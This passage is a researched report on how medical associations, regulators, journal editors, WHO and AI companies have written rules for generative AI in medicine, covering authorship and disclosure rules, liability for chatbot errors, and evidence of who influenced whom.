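# How medical bodies and AI companies have shaped the safety rules for generative AI in medicine

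## Who writes rules for medical AI, and what each can enforce

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other material on request. Doctors use it to draft notes, summarise records and check their reasoning, and patients ask general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude questions they might otherwise have asked a doctor. Two groups write safety rules for these uses. The medical bodies are organisations that represent or govern medicine: professional associations, journal editors, licensing boards, health regulators and the World Health Organization. The labs are companies that train general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

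Medical bodies' powers long predate chatbots and apply to doctors, papers and products. AI companies decide how a model behaves and who may use it, so a medical association that wants a chatbot to answer differently has to persuade either the company or a legislature. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether such persuasion has worked.

### What the medical bodies can do

The American Medical Association (AMA) is the largest doctors' association in the United States. A reference committee hears each policy proposal and recommends adopting, amending, rejecting or further studying it, and then the AMA's voting assembly, the House of Delegates, decides. An adopted policy goes into a public database and directs the AMA itself, but it doesn't bind hospitals, insurers or software companies. For example, when delegates wanted people to say "physician" for someone with a medical or osteopathic degree,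 they urged the AMA to advocate more for a policy it already had, Fierce Healthcare reported in *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*. Advocacy here means lobbying in Washington and the states, lawsuits, public campaigns, and seats on the bodies that set standards and accredit institutions. The seats draw the least attention but may matter most, because an accreditor can make an association's preference a requirement for hospitals.

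Journal editors can act more quickly, but their power is narrower and doesn't extend to stopping a lab from selling a chatbot. They can refuse a paper whose authors broke the journal's rules on AI, or retract it later. The threat usually works because researchers need publications.

Licensing boards can stop a doctor from practising. The New Mexico Medical Board's *AI Policy* (2025) lists the possible penalties: a letter of concern or reprimand, a fine, compulsory retraining, and suspension or loss of the licence. The board judges the use of AI case by case. Boards like this one belong to the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which was founded in 1912 and has 69 members. The federation itself neither licenses nor disciplines anyone, according to *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (Sherman, 2026), a set of slides giving a federation lawyer's personal views.

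The federation gives boards non-binding advice. In April 2024 its delegates adopted FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), a policy on how boards should approach doctors' use of AI. New Mexico's board cites federation policy, along with an AMA policy on the same subject, in a document that carries penalties.

A medical board can discipline only the people it licenses. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is going ahead with a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions, although the state's medical licensing board called for it to be suspended. In a July 2026 letter published by Public Citizen (2026), eleven organisations complained about this and asked the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) to press boards to oppose such systems until their legality and safety have been reviewed. In May, FSMB (2026)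 had already announced a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines, with particular emphasis on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no physician supervision.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices may be sold in the United States, and it can order a maker to stop selling one that lacks the required clearance. A medical device is anything "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in treating or preventing disease, according to the definition quoted in *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, an explainer by the consultancy Hardian Health. Software can meet this definition.

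A product's intended use is what its maker says or shows it is for, so two companies could sell nearly identical code and only the one that advertises a diagnosis would be selling a medical device. *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a bulletin from the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, says legal risk still depends on marketing under the FDA's newest guidance.

In December 2016, Congress narrowed the definition of a device through the 21st Century Cures Act, which excludes software that supports a clinician's decisions if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, must make its recommendations to a health professional, and must let that professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software. The FDA replaced its 2022 interpretation of these criteria on 6 January 2026, according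 to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), another law firm's summary. The exemption does not cover software aimed at patients, because they are not health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* confirms that the agency's existing policies still apply to device software for patients or caregivers. The case for not regulating a general chatbot as a device therefore has to rest on intended use, on the argument that its maker offers it for general purposes and for medicine only incidentally.

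The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, publishes guidance that governments may write into law or ignore. It cannot fine an AI company or license a product. Its guidance probably matters most in countries whose own regulators lack the staff to write rules for AI.

### What the labs write

A usage policy sets out what a lab's customers may not do with its models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers anyone who submits inputs to its products, including people using the Claude app, companies building software on the model, and those companies' users. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to a policy tracker, ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed eight days later. Both companies require customers to involve a professional when they use the models to give other people medical advice tailored to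 an individual's situation. OpenAI adds that its rules do not replace professional duties, so doctors still answer to their licensing board even for uses the lab permits.

Anthropic enforces this policy itself. It monitors use and may warn a customer or slow, limit or close their account. According to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, roughly one for every ten appeals. The ban total covers breaches of every kind, including use from countries Anthropic doesn't serve, so it doesn't show how often the company enforces its medical rules.

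OpenAI used to check products in advance. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval after submitting an application, and that November it stopped requiring them to register one. It turned to monitoring instead, which is closer to how a licensing board works than to how the FDA does. A lab can also waive its own rules. OpenAI grants exceptions to particular partners case by case, and Anthropic may adjust restrictions in contracts with certain government customers.

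A model specification describes how the model itself should behave, whoever is using it. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is Claude's constitution. The Model Spec gives every instruction a level of authority. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), hard rules rank highest and no user or developer can override them, while defaults rank lower and apply until someone asks for something else. A hospital building a tool for its own cardiologists could therefore switch off "suggest seeing a doctor" if the lab had made it a default, but not if it were a hard rule.

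OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for human readers. Anthropic wrote *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) mainly for the model and uses it directly in training. According to *Claude’s new constitution*, the post that introduced it, Claude uses the document to write practice conversations and example answers and to rank possible responses, and Anthropic can use the results to train later models. The constitution also allows for separate, more specific guidelines and lists medical advice among its examples.

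Nobody outside the lab can enforce a model specification. The lab trains its models to follow it and tests how closely they do. OpenAI aims for its Model Spec to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead. The company says its models fall short because training lags behind the text, sometimes teaches the wrong thing, never covers every situation, and can produce right answers for reasons that fail in new cases. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026, it again conceded that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Mowshowitz (2026), in the line-by-line commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reads the order of authority as essentially unchanged. A model specification is much better evidence of what a lab wants its models to do than of what they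 will tell a patient.

Product terms are the contract between the lab and the user, and they settle who bears the loss when something goes wrong. Courts and arbitrators enforce them, and they are the only kind of lab document that outsiders routinely interpret. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside Europe and the United Kingdom, people use the model's output at their "sole risk" and agree not to treat it as a substitute for professional advice. They also agree not to use output about a person to make medical decisions about that person. OpenAI caps its total liability at $100 or the last twelve months' fees, whichever is greater, so someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 under the contract. Most disputes go to a private arbitrator individually, unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening the account. These terms apply only as far as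 local law allows, and some states and countries do not enforce such limits.

### One question, three kinds of answer

Suppose a man of 55 has had a tight chest since dinner and wants to know whether it can wait until morning.

If he asks his doctor, the doctor must meet the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent clinician would do with the same patient. That probably means asking about breathlessness and pain in the arm or jaw, and sending him for an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. A doctor who recommends an antacid and rest may have committed malpractice, which is a failure to meet the standard of care that harms the patient. The man or his family would have to prove both the failure and the harm, usually with another doctor as expert witness. The doctor's insurer normally pays any damages. The licensing board can open its own case whether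 or not anyone sues.

Suppose FDA-cleared software for detecting heart attacks reads a patient's electrocardiogram at a clinic and misses one. The maker has told the FDA what the software is for and supplied evidence about its performance. If a flaw in the design or warnings caused the harm, the patient can sue the maker under product-liability law. The clinician who relied on the reading still owes the patient the standard of care, so dividing the blame may take a long time, but there will be a written record of what the software was supposed to do.

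With a general chatbot there may be no such record. No doctor has taken him on as a patient, and no regulator has examined the product for this purpose. Malpractice law is hard to apply because its standard of care is defined for clinicians. He could still sue the lab for negligence or for selling a defective product. The lab would cite the terms he accepted, and courts have not settled how far such terms protect it. Meanwhile, he bears the consequences of the mistake. If his doctor had consulted the same chatbot and passed on its answer, the doctor would be responsible for it, as with the antacid.

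### How to recognise influence

If a medical body asks for something in March and a lab's policy contains it by June, the timing alone doesn't show that the request caused the change. The changelog in OpenAI's usage policy has fourteen entries between February 2021 and October 2026, about one every five months on average, and the labs also revise their model specifications and terms. Medical bodies publish on AI all year round, so some lab will nearly always have changed something soon after some medical body spoke. A single event, such as a death reported in the newspapers, can also prompt both to act at the same time.

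Four signs make a claim of influence more credible. One is that the later text credits the earlier one, as New Mexico's board did with the federation's policy. Credit is the most direct evidence, though an organisation may cite a respected name for a decision it had already made. The labs rarely give such credit. None of the fourteen changelog entries mentions a medical body, but OpenAI attributes many changes in the Model Spec to public feedback without saying whose, so a missing credit doesn't rule out influence.

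Borrowed wording or concepts are another sign of influence, and rarer ones are stronger evidence. The AMA prefers to read "AI" as "augmented intelligence", a tool that assists a physician and does not replace one. A lab that started using that phrase would almost certainly have got it from doctors, while a phrase as common as "human review" could have come from anywhere.

A third sign is that conduct changes after a demand, which can be checked only if the demand is specific. Utah's licensing board made a specific demand when it called for the suspension of the prescription pilot, but the pilot went ahead. A general appeal for "responsible" AI is too vague for anyone to check whether it was met.

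The remaining sign of influence is that no simpler cause explains the change, such as a lawsuit, a new statute or an upcoming product launch. OpenAI's October 2026 revision shows why this test is needed. It clarified the company's requirement that a human review high-stakes actions, including medical ones, after the federation formed its workgroup on unsupervised AI in May and the eleven organisations wrote their letter in July. A statute or a general tidying of the rules explains the change at least as well as the doctors' actions do, although the timing is consistent with influence. Medicine is one of twelve areas on OpenAI's list, along with housing, credit and migration, and much of the list resembles the high-risk categories in the European Union's AI Act. The same revision also dealt with national security and with customers who train rival models on OpenAI's output.

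## Medical journals: authorship, disclosure and editorials on chatbots

Three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a preprint (a paper posted before peer review) on the medical archive medRxiv listed the chatbot as its third author. Kung and colleagues had tested ChatGPT on questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, and it scored close to the pass mark of about 60%. *PLOS Digital Health* published the study in February 2023 as *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, without listing ChatGPT as an author.

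*Nature* had reported on four such papers that January. Flanagin, who runs editorial operations at the AMA's medical journal, JAMA, followed up on them in *AI in Scholarly Publishing* (2024). The oldest, a preprint from June 2022, predates ChatGPT and names an earlier OpenAI model, GPT, with OpenAI as its affiliation. An essay on the drug rapamycin in *Oncoscience* listed ChatGPT, and Flanagin notes no correction to it. O'Connor's *Corrigendum to "Open artificial intelligence platforms in nursing education"* (2023) corrected the remaining paper within weeks.

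Shortly after publishing a paper in *Critical Care*, a journal for intensive-care doctors, Salvagno, Taccone and Gerli (2023) also removed ChatGPT from its byline to comply with their publisher's policy. In *Correction to: Can artificial intelligence help for scientific writing?*, they explained that authorship carries accountability, "which cannot be effectively applied to LLMs" (large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots).

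### Why software cannot be an author

Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which requires every author to meet all four of its conditions. An author must have contributed substantially to the work, helped to write or revise it, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for it, which includes making sure that any questions about its accuracy are investigated and resolved.

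In *Can ChatGPT Be Considered an Author of a Medical Article?*, Ide, Hawke and Nakayama (2023) checked the chatbot against the criteria for authorship. They concluded that, with suitable prompts, it could contribute to a paper and draft it, but could not approve the paper or be accountable for it.

If a published trial gives a dose ten times too high and a reader complains, the editor asks the authors for their original data. If they can't produce it, the journal may retract the paper and their university may open an investigation. A chatbot can't be held accountable in this way because it has no original data to provide and no career at risk.

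Zielinski, Winker and colleagues (2023) wrote on behalf of the World Association of Medical Editors (WAME), in *Chatbots, Generative AI, and Scholarly Manuscripts*, that in most countries an author must be a legal person. They noted that a chatbot has no standing to sign a conflict-of-interest statement and no affiliation apart from its developer. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals on misconduct, made a similar point about copyright and licence agreements in guidance quoted in *Best Practices for Using AI Tools as an Author, Peer Reviewer, or Editor*.

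A model that never made a mistake would still fail the accountability condition, so the rule can stay in place as the software improves. But a byline gives credit as well as responsibility, and the rule doesn't settle who should get credit for a model's work. At a panel of journal editors in August 2026, an audience member asked who should get the credit if a powerful system produced correct and creative research. *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026) reports that two panellists accepted that AI might eventually supply a major share of a paper's intellectual content, but the panel had no answer on credit.

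### From disclosure to prohibition

If people must answer for everything in a paper, editors need to know which parts the software produced. The *Science* journals initially set the strictest rule, banning AI-generated text unless an editor permitted it and treating violations as scientific misconduct. Ide and colleagues thought the ban was premature because it might deny researchers a useful tool. Medical editors mostly chose to require disclosure of AI use instead.

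WAME issued its recommendations on 20 January 2023 and revised them that May. Authors who use a chatbot to draft text should acknowledge it and give the prompts. If they use one for analysis, they should also report the tool's version and the time and date of the query, so that others can try to repeat the work.

In early 2023, Flanagin and three fellow JAMA editors wrote that AI tools "do not qualify for authorship". Authors had to describe any content that AI had created or edited and name the tool, its version, its maker and the dates of use. The editors discouraged AI-generated images unless they were part of the research.

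ICMJE added its own AI rules in May 2023, as EMWA's *ICMJE Recommendations Update (May 2023)* (2023) records. ICMJE (2024) revised its advice on acknowledging AI and on using it in peer review, and ICMJE (2026) gave AI its own section. Authors must now disclose AI use in both the cover letter and the paper. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* says that failing to do so may count as misconduct. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* says that reviewers and editors should not upload a manuscript to a system that can't guarantee confidentiality unless the authors explicitly agree.

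The AMA's House of Delegates took up the subject in June 2025, more than two years after the association's own journal, JAMA. Robeznieks (2025) reported in *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* that delegates voted to support policies that require authors to disclose their use of generative AI, so that reviewers can look for intentional and unintentional misrepresentation. Delegates also backed efforts against research fraud. An AMA council had told them that journals were caught in an "arms race" between software that detects AI-written papers and the makers of software that writes them. JAMA already required this disclosure, but the vote gave the AMA a position to lobby for.

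In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues examined 82,829 manuscripts submitted to 13 JAMA Network journals between September 2023 and May 2025. Authors declared AI use in 2.7% of them, though the monthly rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2%. Half of those who declared it said they used AI for language and editing, and 8.2% said they used it to generate or draft content.

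The true figure is probably much higher. Sakhnovsky reports in *Can JAMA Network Authors Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Content?* that nearly 30% of the more than 1,600 scientists in a 2023 *Nature* survey said they had used generative AI to help write manuscripts. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the survey covered other fields and JAMA exempts basic grammar and spelling checks. Still, Perlis and colleagues themselves think underreporting is likely.

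In August 2026 JAMA's editors replaced a general requirement that authors disclose AI use with rules for particular tasks. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) describes a table of acceptable and unacceptable uses, with reasons for the prohibitions. Authors may use AI in their research methods, graphs of their results, literature searches and translation if they disclose it. They may not use it to draft opinion articles, letters or replies to reviewers. They also may not use clinical images created or altered with AI, except as a declared part of the research method.

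Accounts differ on whether authors may use AI to generate or format references. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), a summary whose author used AI to research and organise it, describes a complete ban. Yan and colleagues' account of the August panel quotes Yulin Hswen, an associate editor at JAMA, describing such use as "discouraged".

RheumNow reports that editors made the change because they were seeing more invented citations, some crediting real researchers with papers that don't exist, and a surge of letters and opinion pieces from people with no expertise in the topic. In line with this account, the odds that authors declared AI use were 1.63 times as high for letters as for original research, and 1.44 times as high for Viewpoints, a type of opinion article.

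Enforcement is weak, however. JAMA keeps a record of reviewers whom editors suspect of using AI, but Hswen told the panel that suspicions are hard to prove and good reviewers are scarce. AI use by authors is also hard to prove, and the ban gives people who used to disclose AI help with letters a reason to hide it. It may therefore reduce disclosure more than it reduces use.

### What a study of a chatbot must report

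Papers that test chatbots need different rules. A finding that "ChatGPT" answered 70% of questions correctly means little by itself, because OpenAI has sold many models under that name and the wording of a question can change the answer.

Medical journals use reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a paper must state. Under JAMA's 2024 guidance, authors who use AI in a study should give the prompts, the order in which they entered them and any revisions, and explain how they dealt with bias and inaccurate output. Sakhnovsky's November 2024 list of recommended checklists covers clinical trials of AI, medical imaging and statistical prediction models, but includes none specific to chatbots.

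Two reporting guidelines were published in 2025. TRIPOD-LLM covers health research that uses large language models, and CHART covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. CHART requires researchers to identify the exact model and version, say when they queried it, and define what they counted as a good answer. Readers can then tell whether a poor result came from a model still in use or one that its maker has retired.

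These checklists could improve the evidence about labs' products, but people have to follow them only if they want to publish in a journal that enforces them. A lab can instead post its results on its own website, as OpenAI did with HealthBench, its test of medical answers.

### What editors asked of developers

Medical editors had plenty to say about chatbots in these years and asked very little of the companies that make them.

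Medical journal editors hold authors responsible for the accuracy of the chatbot output they use. Zielinski and colleagues blamed much of the bias and plagiarism in that output on the algorithms and training material, which developers choose. They also warned that a developer might build a chatbot to leave out sources that contradict its answers, but proposed that authors find the missing sources themselves. In 2026, JAMA's editors reaffirmed that authors are responsible for everything they submit, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

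Editors hold the human author responsible for whatever the software produces, much as people rely on the output at their own risk under OpenAI's terms of use. Editors wanted someone they could question, while a company has an obvious interest in limiting its liability. But the editors' rule also suits the labs, since a journal that finds an invented reference will pursue the author who submitted it.

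WAME asked that all editors have tools to detect AI-generated content, regardless of their ability to pay, because false information in a medical journal can harm patients. This was the closest it came to making a demand on industry, but it didn't say who should build or pay for the tools.

OpenAI released a free detector on 31 January 2023, eleven days after WAME first made this request, though it presented the tool mainly as a response to teachers' worries about student essays. The detector caught only about a quarter of AI-written text in OpenAI's own tests, and the company withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. Editors still had no reliable detector when the August 2026 panel met.

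Other editors wrote only about publishing. Kaebnick, Magnus and colleagues (2023), in *Editors' statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies in scholarly journal publishing*, discussed whether AI would augment or replace the work of authors, reviewers and editors at bioethics and humanities journals. Else (2023) reported an early comment from the AI industry that also focused on journals' responsibilities. Irene Solaiman, then a researcher at Hugging Face, suggested that medical journals might have to verify information more rigorously because errors could endanger people.

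The AMA was more direct with developers on patient care. At its June 2025 meeting, delegates called on health AI developers to label their tools' output and disclose the algorithm's confidence level. They also wanted regulators or specialist societies, rather than the developer, to judge whether a tool's decisions are explainable.

### Computer scientists and the labs' own papers

AI lab researchers publish mostly at computer-science conferences, so they are subject to those conferences' rules more often than to JAMA's. In January 2023, the month WAME issued its recommendations, the large International Conference on Machine Learning banned papers written by ChatGPT. Most of the field then settled on disclosure.

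Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosure rules at 35 of 65 leading conferences and at all four of the major societies they examined. Twenty-one of the conferences refer to the policy of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Like the medical editors, the ACM does not accept AI tools as authors and requires authors to disclose AI-generated content.

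The ACM is far more permissive than JAMA about what AI may generate. Its sample acknowledgement lists "text, tables, graphs, code, data, citations" as ChatGPT's output, a use of AI that JAMA's editors at the very least discourage. The societies have each made only one to four minor changes to their policies since early 2023, while JAMA's editors have moved from disclosure to a list of prohibitions.

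Computer scientists disclose AI use much more often than medical researchers do. Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosures in 40% of the papers accepted by EMNLP, a language-technology conference, in 2025, and in 64% of those submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, for 2026. Heavier use and a more relaxed attitude probably explain much of the difference. But among papers with a disclosure, 98% at EMNLP and 77% at ICLR lacked a statement that the authors took responsibility for the AI-assisted work, which JAMA requires its authors to confirm.

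OpenAI's publication policy predated the medical editors' rules. The November 2022 version required people who published writing produced partly with the company's models to make the AI's role clear to readers. OpenAI offered them a sample statement in which the author takes ultimate responsibility for the text. Six months later, ICMJE also required disclosure and human responsibility.

### Who changed whose rules

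That order of events is strong evidence against the idea that medical journals shaped the labs' rules on publication. OpenAI could not have borrowed the wording from guidance that editors had not yet written, and it credits no medical body in the changelog of its usage policy. The labs also did not change their conduct in response to a specific demand. Authors and publishers made the changes to bylines. The detector is the only step by a lab that might have been a response to the journals, and teachers' complaints explain it better.

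There is good evidence that AI companies also influenced medical journals. Zielinski and colleagues say they revised WAME's recommendations because chatbots were proliferating, and they name ChatGPT, Bard and Bing as tools that authors had used. Journals rewrote their instructions, added questions to their submission forms and corrected published papers, and no new statute or lawsuit explains why they all began in the same few months. Editors had to respond because their authors had started using the product OpenAI released, though OpenAI never asked them for any of these changes.

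## The World Health Organization's requests to AI developers

Medical editors mostly wrote rules for authors. WHO has put its requests to AI developers directly, although it cannot make them comply.

The World Health Organization's (WHO) requests began with six principles in June 2021, as UN News' *WHO guidance on Artificial Intelligence to improve healthcare, mitigate risks worldwide* (2021) reported. Under these principles, AI for health should protect people's autonomy, promote their well-being and safety, be transparent and explainable, have someone accountable for it, be inclusive and fair, and be responsive and sustainable. Experts deliberated for 18 months to produce the guidance, according to WHO's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health*. Most medical AI then did one or two narrow jobs, such as reading a scan, so its makers knew what it was for.

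On 16 May 2023, WHO (2023) warned that language models could give plausible but completely wrong answers, reproduce bias in their training data, mishandle personal data and help people spread health disinformation. It asked for "clear evidence of benefit" before doctors, health systems or individuals used them widely in routine care. By then the request was hard to carry out, because ChatGPT, which had no fixed purpose, had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users that January, and people could ask it medical questions without a health ministry's permission.

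WHO's detailed requests are in *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, published in January 2024. It covers large multimodal models, which can take in and produce several kinds of material, such as text and images. WHO includes the language models behind chatbots in this category. WHO's group of 20 experts met every two weeks for about four months. Neither the expert group nor the list of outside reviewers includes anyone from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

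WHO promised to update the guidance as the technology changed. BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health* (2025) dates the guidance to 2025 but describes no change to its recommendations. A WHO report on AI-related health research (2026) is for researchers, ethics committees, regulators, funders and policymakers. WHO's requests to AI developers are therefore still the ones it made in 2024.

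### Developers, providers and deployers

WHO divides duties according to who controls the model at each stage. Suppose OpenAI trains a model, a start-up builds it into a symptom checker, and a hospital offers the checker to its patients. WHO calls OpenAI the developer, the start-up the provider and the hospital the deployer. When someone types symptoms directly into ChatGPT, OpenAI has all three roles.

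| Stage | Who must act | Risks to address |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Developers, under government rules | Bias; privacy; poor treatment of workers who filter training data; energy and water use; false or hateful content; safety and cybersecurity; loss of human authority over knowledge; control by a few companies |
| Provision | Developers and providers, with governments assessing products | Bias across a health system; false information; privacy of what users type; manipulation; automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer uncritically |
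| Deployment | Deployers, with continuing duties for developers and providers | Wrong answers; bias; privacy; cost and access; effects on jobs; automation bias and loss of skills; poorer contact between patients and clinicians |

Only ten of WHO's 41 recommendations are for developers to carry out themselves, and most of the others are for governments. WHO made developers responsible for training data because no one who later deploys or uses a model can fix that data; a hospital, for example, can't remove bias from data it has never seen.

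WHO reported that several of the largest technology companies were lobbying officials, including in the European Union, to regulate risky applications but not the underlying models. The companies argued that oversight of the models would shift the whole burden to developers. WHO accepted that a developer should not answer for every use of its model. But it thought providers and users could not carry the burden alone, since they had no part in building the model and might not understand its limits. It took no position on whether governments should assess every general-purpose model or only the largest. Its experts worried that rules covering all of them might entrench the biggest companies, because only those companies could afford to comply.

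WHO addresses developers whose models "shall or could be used" in health care, so foreseeable use is enough. This is much wider than the FDA's test of intended use. Under WHO's scheme, a developer can stay out of medicine by refusing medical customers, blocking health questions, or attaching a clear warning to its answers and directing people to proper help. Otherwise it takes on duties "that only it can satisfy".

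### Six requests and the labs' record

WHO wants clinicians, patients and other users involved from the early stages of development, when they can still change what a company builds. It suggests "human oversight colleges", panels that would include patient representatives. OpenAI had physicians write the scoring criteria for HealthBench, and Google had clinicians and lay people rate answers from Med-PaLM, its medical model. Anthropic sought outside experts' comments on Claude's constitution as a whole, not specifically on medicine. All three companies have partly met WHO's request, Anthropic the least. Rating a trained model's answers can improve the next model, but it gives doctors and patients little say in what the company builds.

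Labs have barely met WHO's request on training data. WHO asked developers to disclose enough for users to notice gaps in the data. A clinic in Uganda choosing a model, for example, might want to know how much of the data concerned malaria, children, or people who speak Luganda. WHO quoted OpenAI's report on its 2023 model, GPT-4, in which the company withheld details of the dataset on grounds of competition and safety. Labs do name broad categories of data, such as public web pages and licensed material, so the request can fairly be called partly met, but the clinic could not learn from these categories how much of the data concerned malaria.

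*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan and Klyman, 2025) found that the average developer's score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the 2025 index used new indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. Even so, they do not support the idea that labs became more open after WHO asked them to.

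WHO also asked developers to anticipate how their models might fail. One technique is a "pre-mortem", in which the team imagines a failure before starting work and reasons backwards to its causes. Another is red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour so that the developer can correct it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all red-team their models and publish some of the results, so they have met this part of the request. In the same recommendation, WHO says models should perform "well-defined tasks", a requirement it carried over from its 2021 guidance. This suits software that analyses X-rays, but a general chatbot can hardly comply because it is designed for a wide range of tasks.

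WHO wanted governments to pass laws requiring developers and providers to assess a model's effects on ethics, human rights, safety and data protection. Independent auditors would check each assessment before and after the model was introduced, and the results would be public. WHO considered a voluntary scheme, like the one agreed between one rich country and the largest companies, "neither sufficient nor sustainable".

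Most testing is still voluntary. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's AI safety institute access to major new models before and after release, and Google has also let outside groups test models early. The labs have partly met the request by letting outsiders examine their models, but these tests concentrate on dangers such as hacking and biological weapons rather than patient safety.

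The request for audits after release has more clearly gone unmet. WHO wanted independent auditors to publish what happened to users once a model was in wide use, with separate results by age, race and disability, for example. Wan and Klyman found that the use and effects of flagship models were also among the subjects companies were most opaque about. Anthropic publishes counts of banned accounts, which show how it enforces its rules but not whether users came to harm. Meeting WHO's request in full would be difficult because an auditor would have to link conversations to personal characteristics and later medical records, and WHO asks for strict protection of that kind of data.

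The last request concerns compensation. Take the man with the tight chest, and suppose a chatbot told him it could wait until morning. To win damages he would normally have to prove that the company was at fault, or its product defective, and that this caused his injury. WHO described three ways to help him:

- Under a presumption of causality, he would show that the company had breached a relevant duty and that a link to the model's answer was likely. The company would then have to disprove the link.
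- Under strict liability, the company would pay for harm caused by an error even if it had been careful.
- A no-fault fund would pay him without anyone having to establish blame, as happens with some vaccine injuries.

WHO conceded that strict liability might discourage the use of more sophisticated models, but thought it might also discourage companies from releasing them before anyone understood the risks. It made a looser recommendation, that governments should make sure victims can claim compensation, however hard it is to assign blame. This request is not met, and the labs' contracts work against it. OpenAI caps what it will pay, and Anthropic and Google also limit their liability.

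### The doctor's share of the blame

The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national doctors' associations, has changed its position on who should be liable. Its first statement on AI (WMA, 2019) held that developers, and those who require doctors to use a system, "must be accountable and liable" for harm from malfunctions or inaccurate output. The WMA reasoned that developers typically know most about the risks and can do most to reduce them.

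In October 2025 the association replaced that statement with a new one. The WMA (2025) now holds that final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment "must always lie with the physician", who must review an AI system's output before it affects a patient's care. It treats legal liability separately, saying that developers, physicians and healthcare organisations should share it in proportion to their roles.

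If hospital software recommends penicillin for a patient with a recorded allergy and the doctor prescribes it, the 2019 statement suggests that the software's maker is responsible, as is the hospital if it made the doctor use the system. The 2025 statement makes the doctor responsible for the prescription and leaves a court to divide the damages.

Doctors keep the final decision under this arrangement and accept more of the blame in return, perhaps more than the association intends. The association opposes "defaulting to a single actor alone" in its statement, but a lab's lawyers could quote the statement's words on final responsibility to argue that the doctor should have caught the mistake.

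Both statements favour the term "augmented intelligence", which probably came from the AMA. The WMA also asks developers to design systems with practising physicians and to be open about how they develop them. Its central safeguard, a physician who checks the output, is missing when a patient consults a chatbot at home. WHO had noticed the same gap in the law, where an American injured after asking a model directly for advice might receive no compensation if exceptions in product or consumer law blocked the claim.

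### Whether governments turn guidance into law

Sceptics can cite plenty in the labs' record to argue that guidance without enforcement changes nothing. WHO's defenders can reply that it advises governments, which can pass laws that labs must obey.

The timing of the best-known laws weakens that reply. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two months before WHO published its principles. The Act has required makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content only since August 2025, but negotiators had agreed on its main terms in December 2023, a month before WHO published its guidance. China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. WHO says its experts used existing and proposed laws to frame their recommendations, so at least some of the ideas came from governments.

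In 2025 the European Commission abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022, which contained the presumption of causality and which WHO had held up as an example. Part of the idea survives in a revised EU law on defective products, which covers software, eases the burden of proof in technically complex cases, and applies to products put on sale after 9 December 2026.

Nearly two-thirds of countries in WHO's European Region use AI in diagnosis, but only one in 12 has a strategy to govern it, according to *WHO warns Europe's AI health governance gap is becoming irreversible* (Stanciuc, 2026). A country without a strategy may still have relevant laws, as every EU member does under the AI Act. But the region is one of the richer parts of the world, and WHO also meant its guidance to help governments with fewer resources.

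WHO offers those governments the more practical option of setting requirements when they buy AI. A health ministry buying a model for its hospitals can require information about training data, a risk assessment and outside audits in the contract, even if the country has no AI law or capable regulator. Such contracts are probably the guidance's best chance of binding a lab, though they don't cover chatbots that people use on their own phones.

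### WHO's influence on the labs

There is little sign that WHO changed what the labs wrote or did. OpenAI doesn't credit WHO in its policy changelog, and none of the three labs has announced a panel under WHO's distinctive name, "human oversight colleges".

WHO suggested that governments use consumer law to restrict wording such as "I think" or "I suggest", which might lead people to credit a model with human qualities. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini still use such phrases.

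The labs did some of what WHO wanted, but this has simpler explanations than WHO's influence. Physicians' ratings help a company improve and sell a product that people already use for medical questions. European law requires summaries of training content. Red teaming was common at the labs before WHO recommended it.

WHO credits several developers of general-purpose models with suggesting red teaming, and mentions one company's plan to submit its models to hackers at the DEF CON convention in August 2023. Red teaming is only one technique in a long document, but this is better evidence that developers influenced WHO than any available evidence that WHO influenced them.

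## What the labs' written rules say about medical advice

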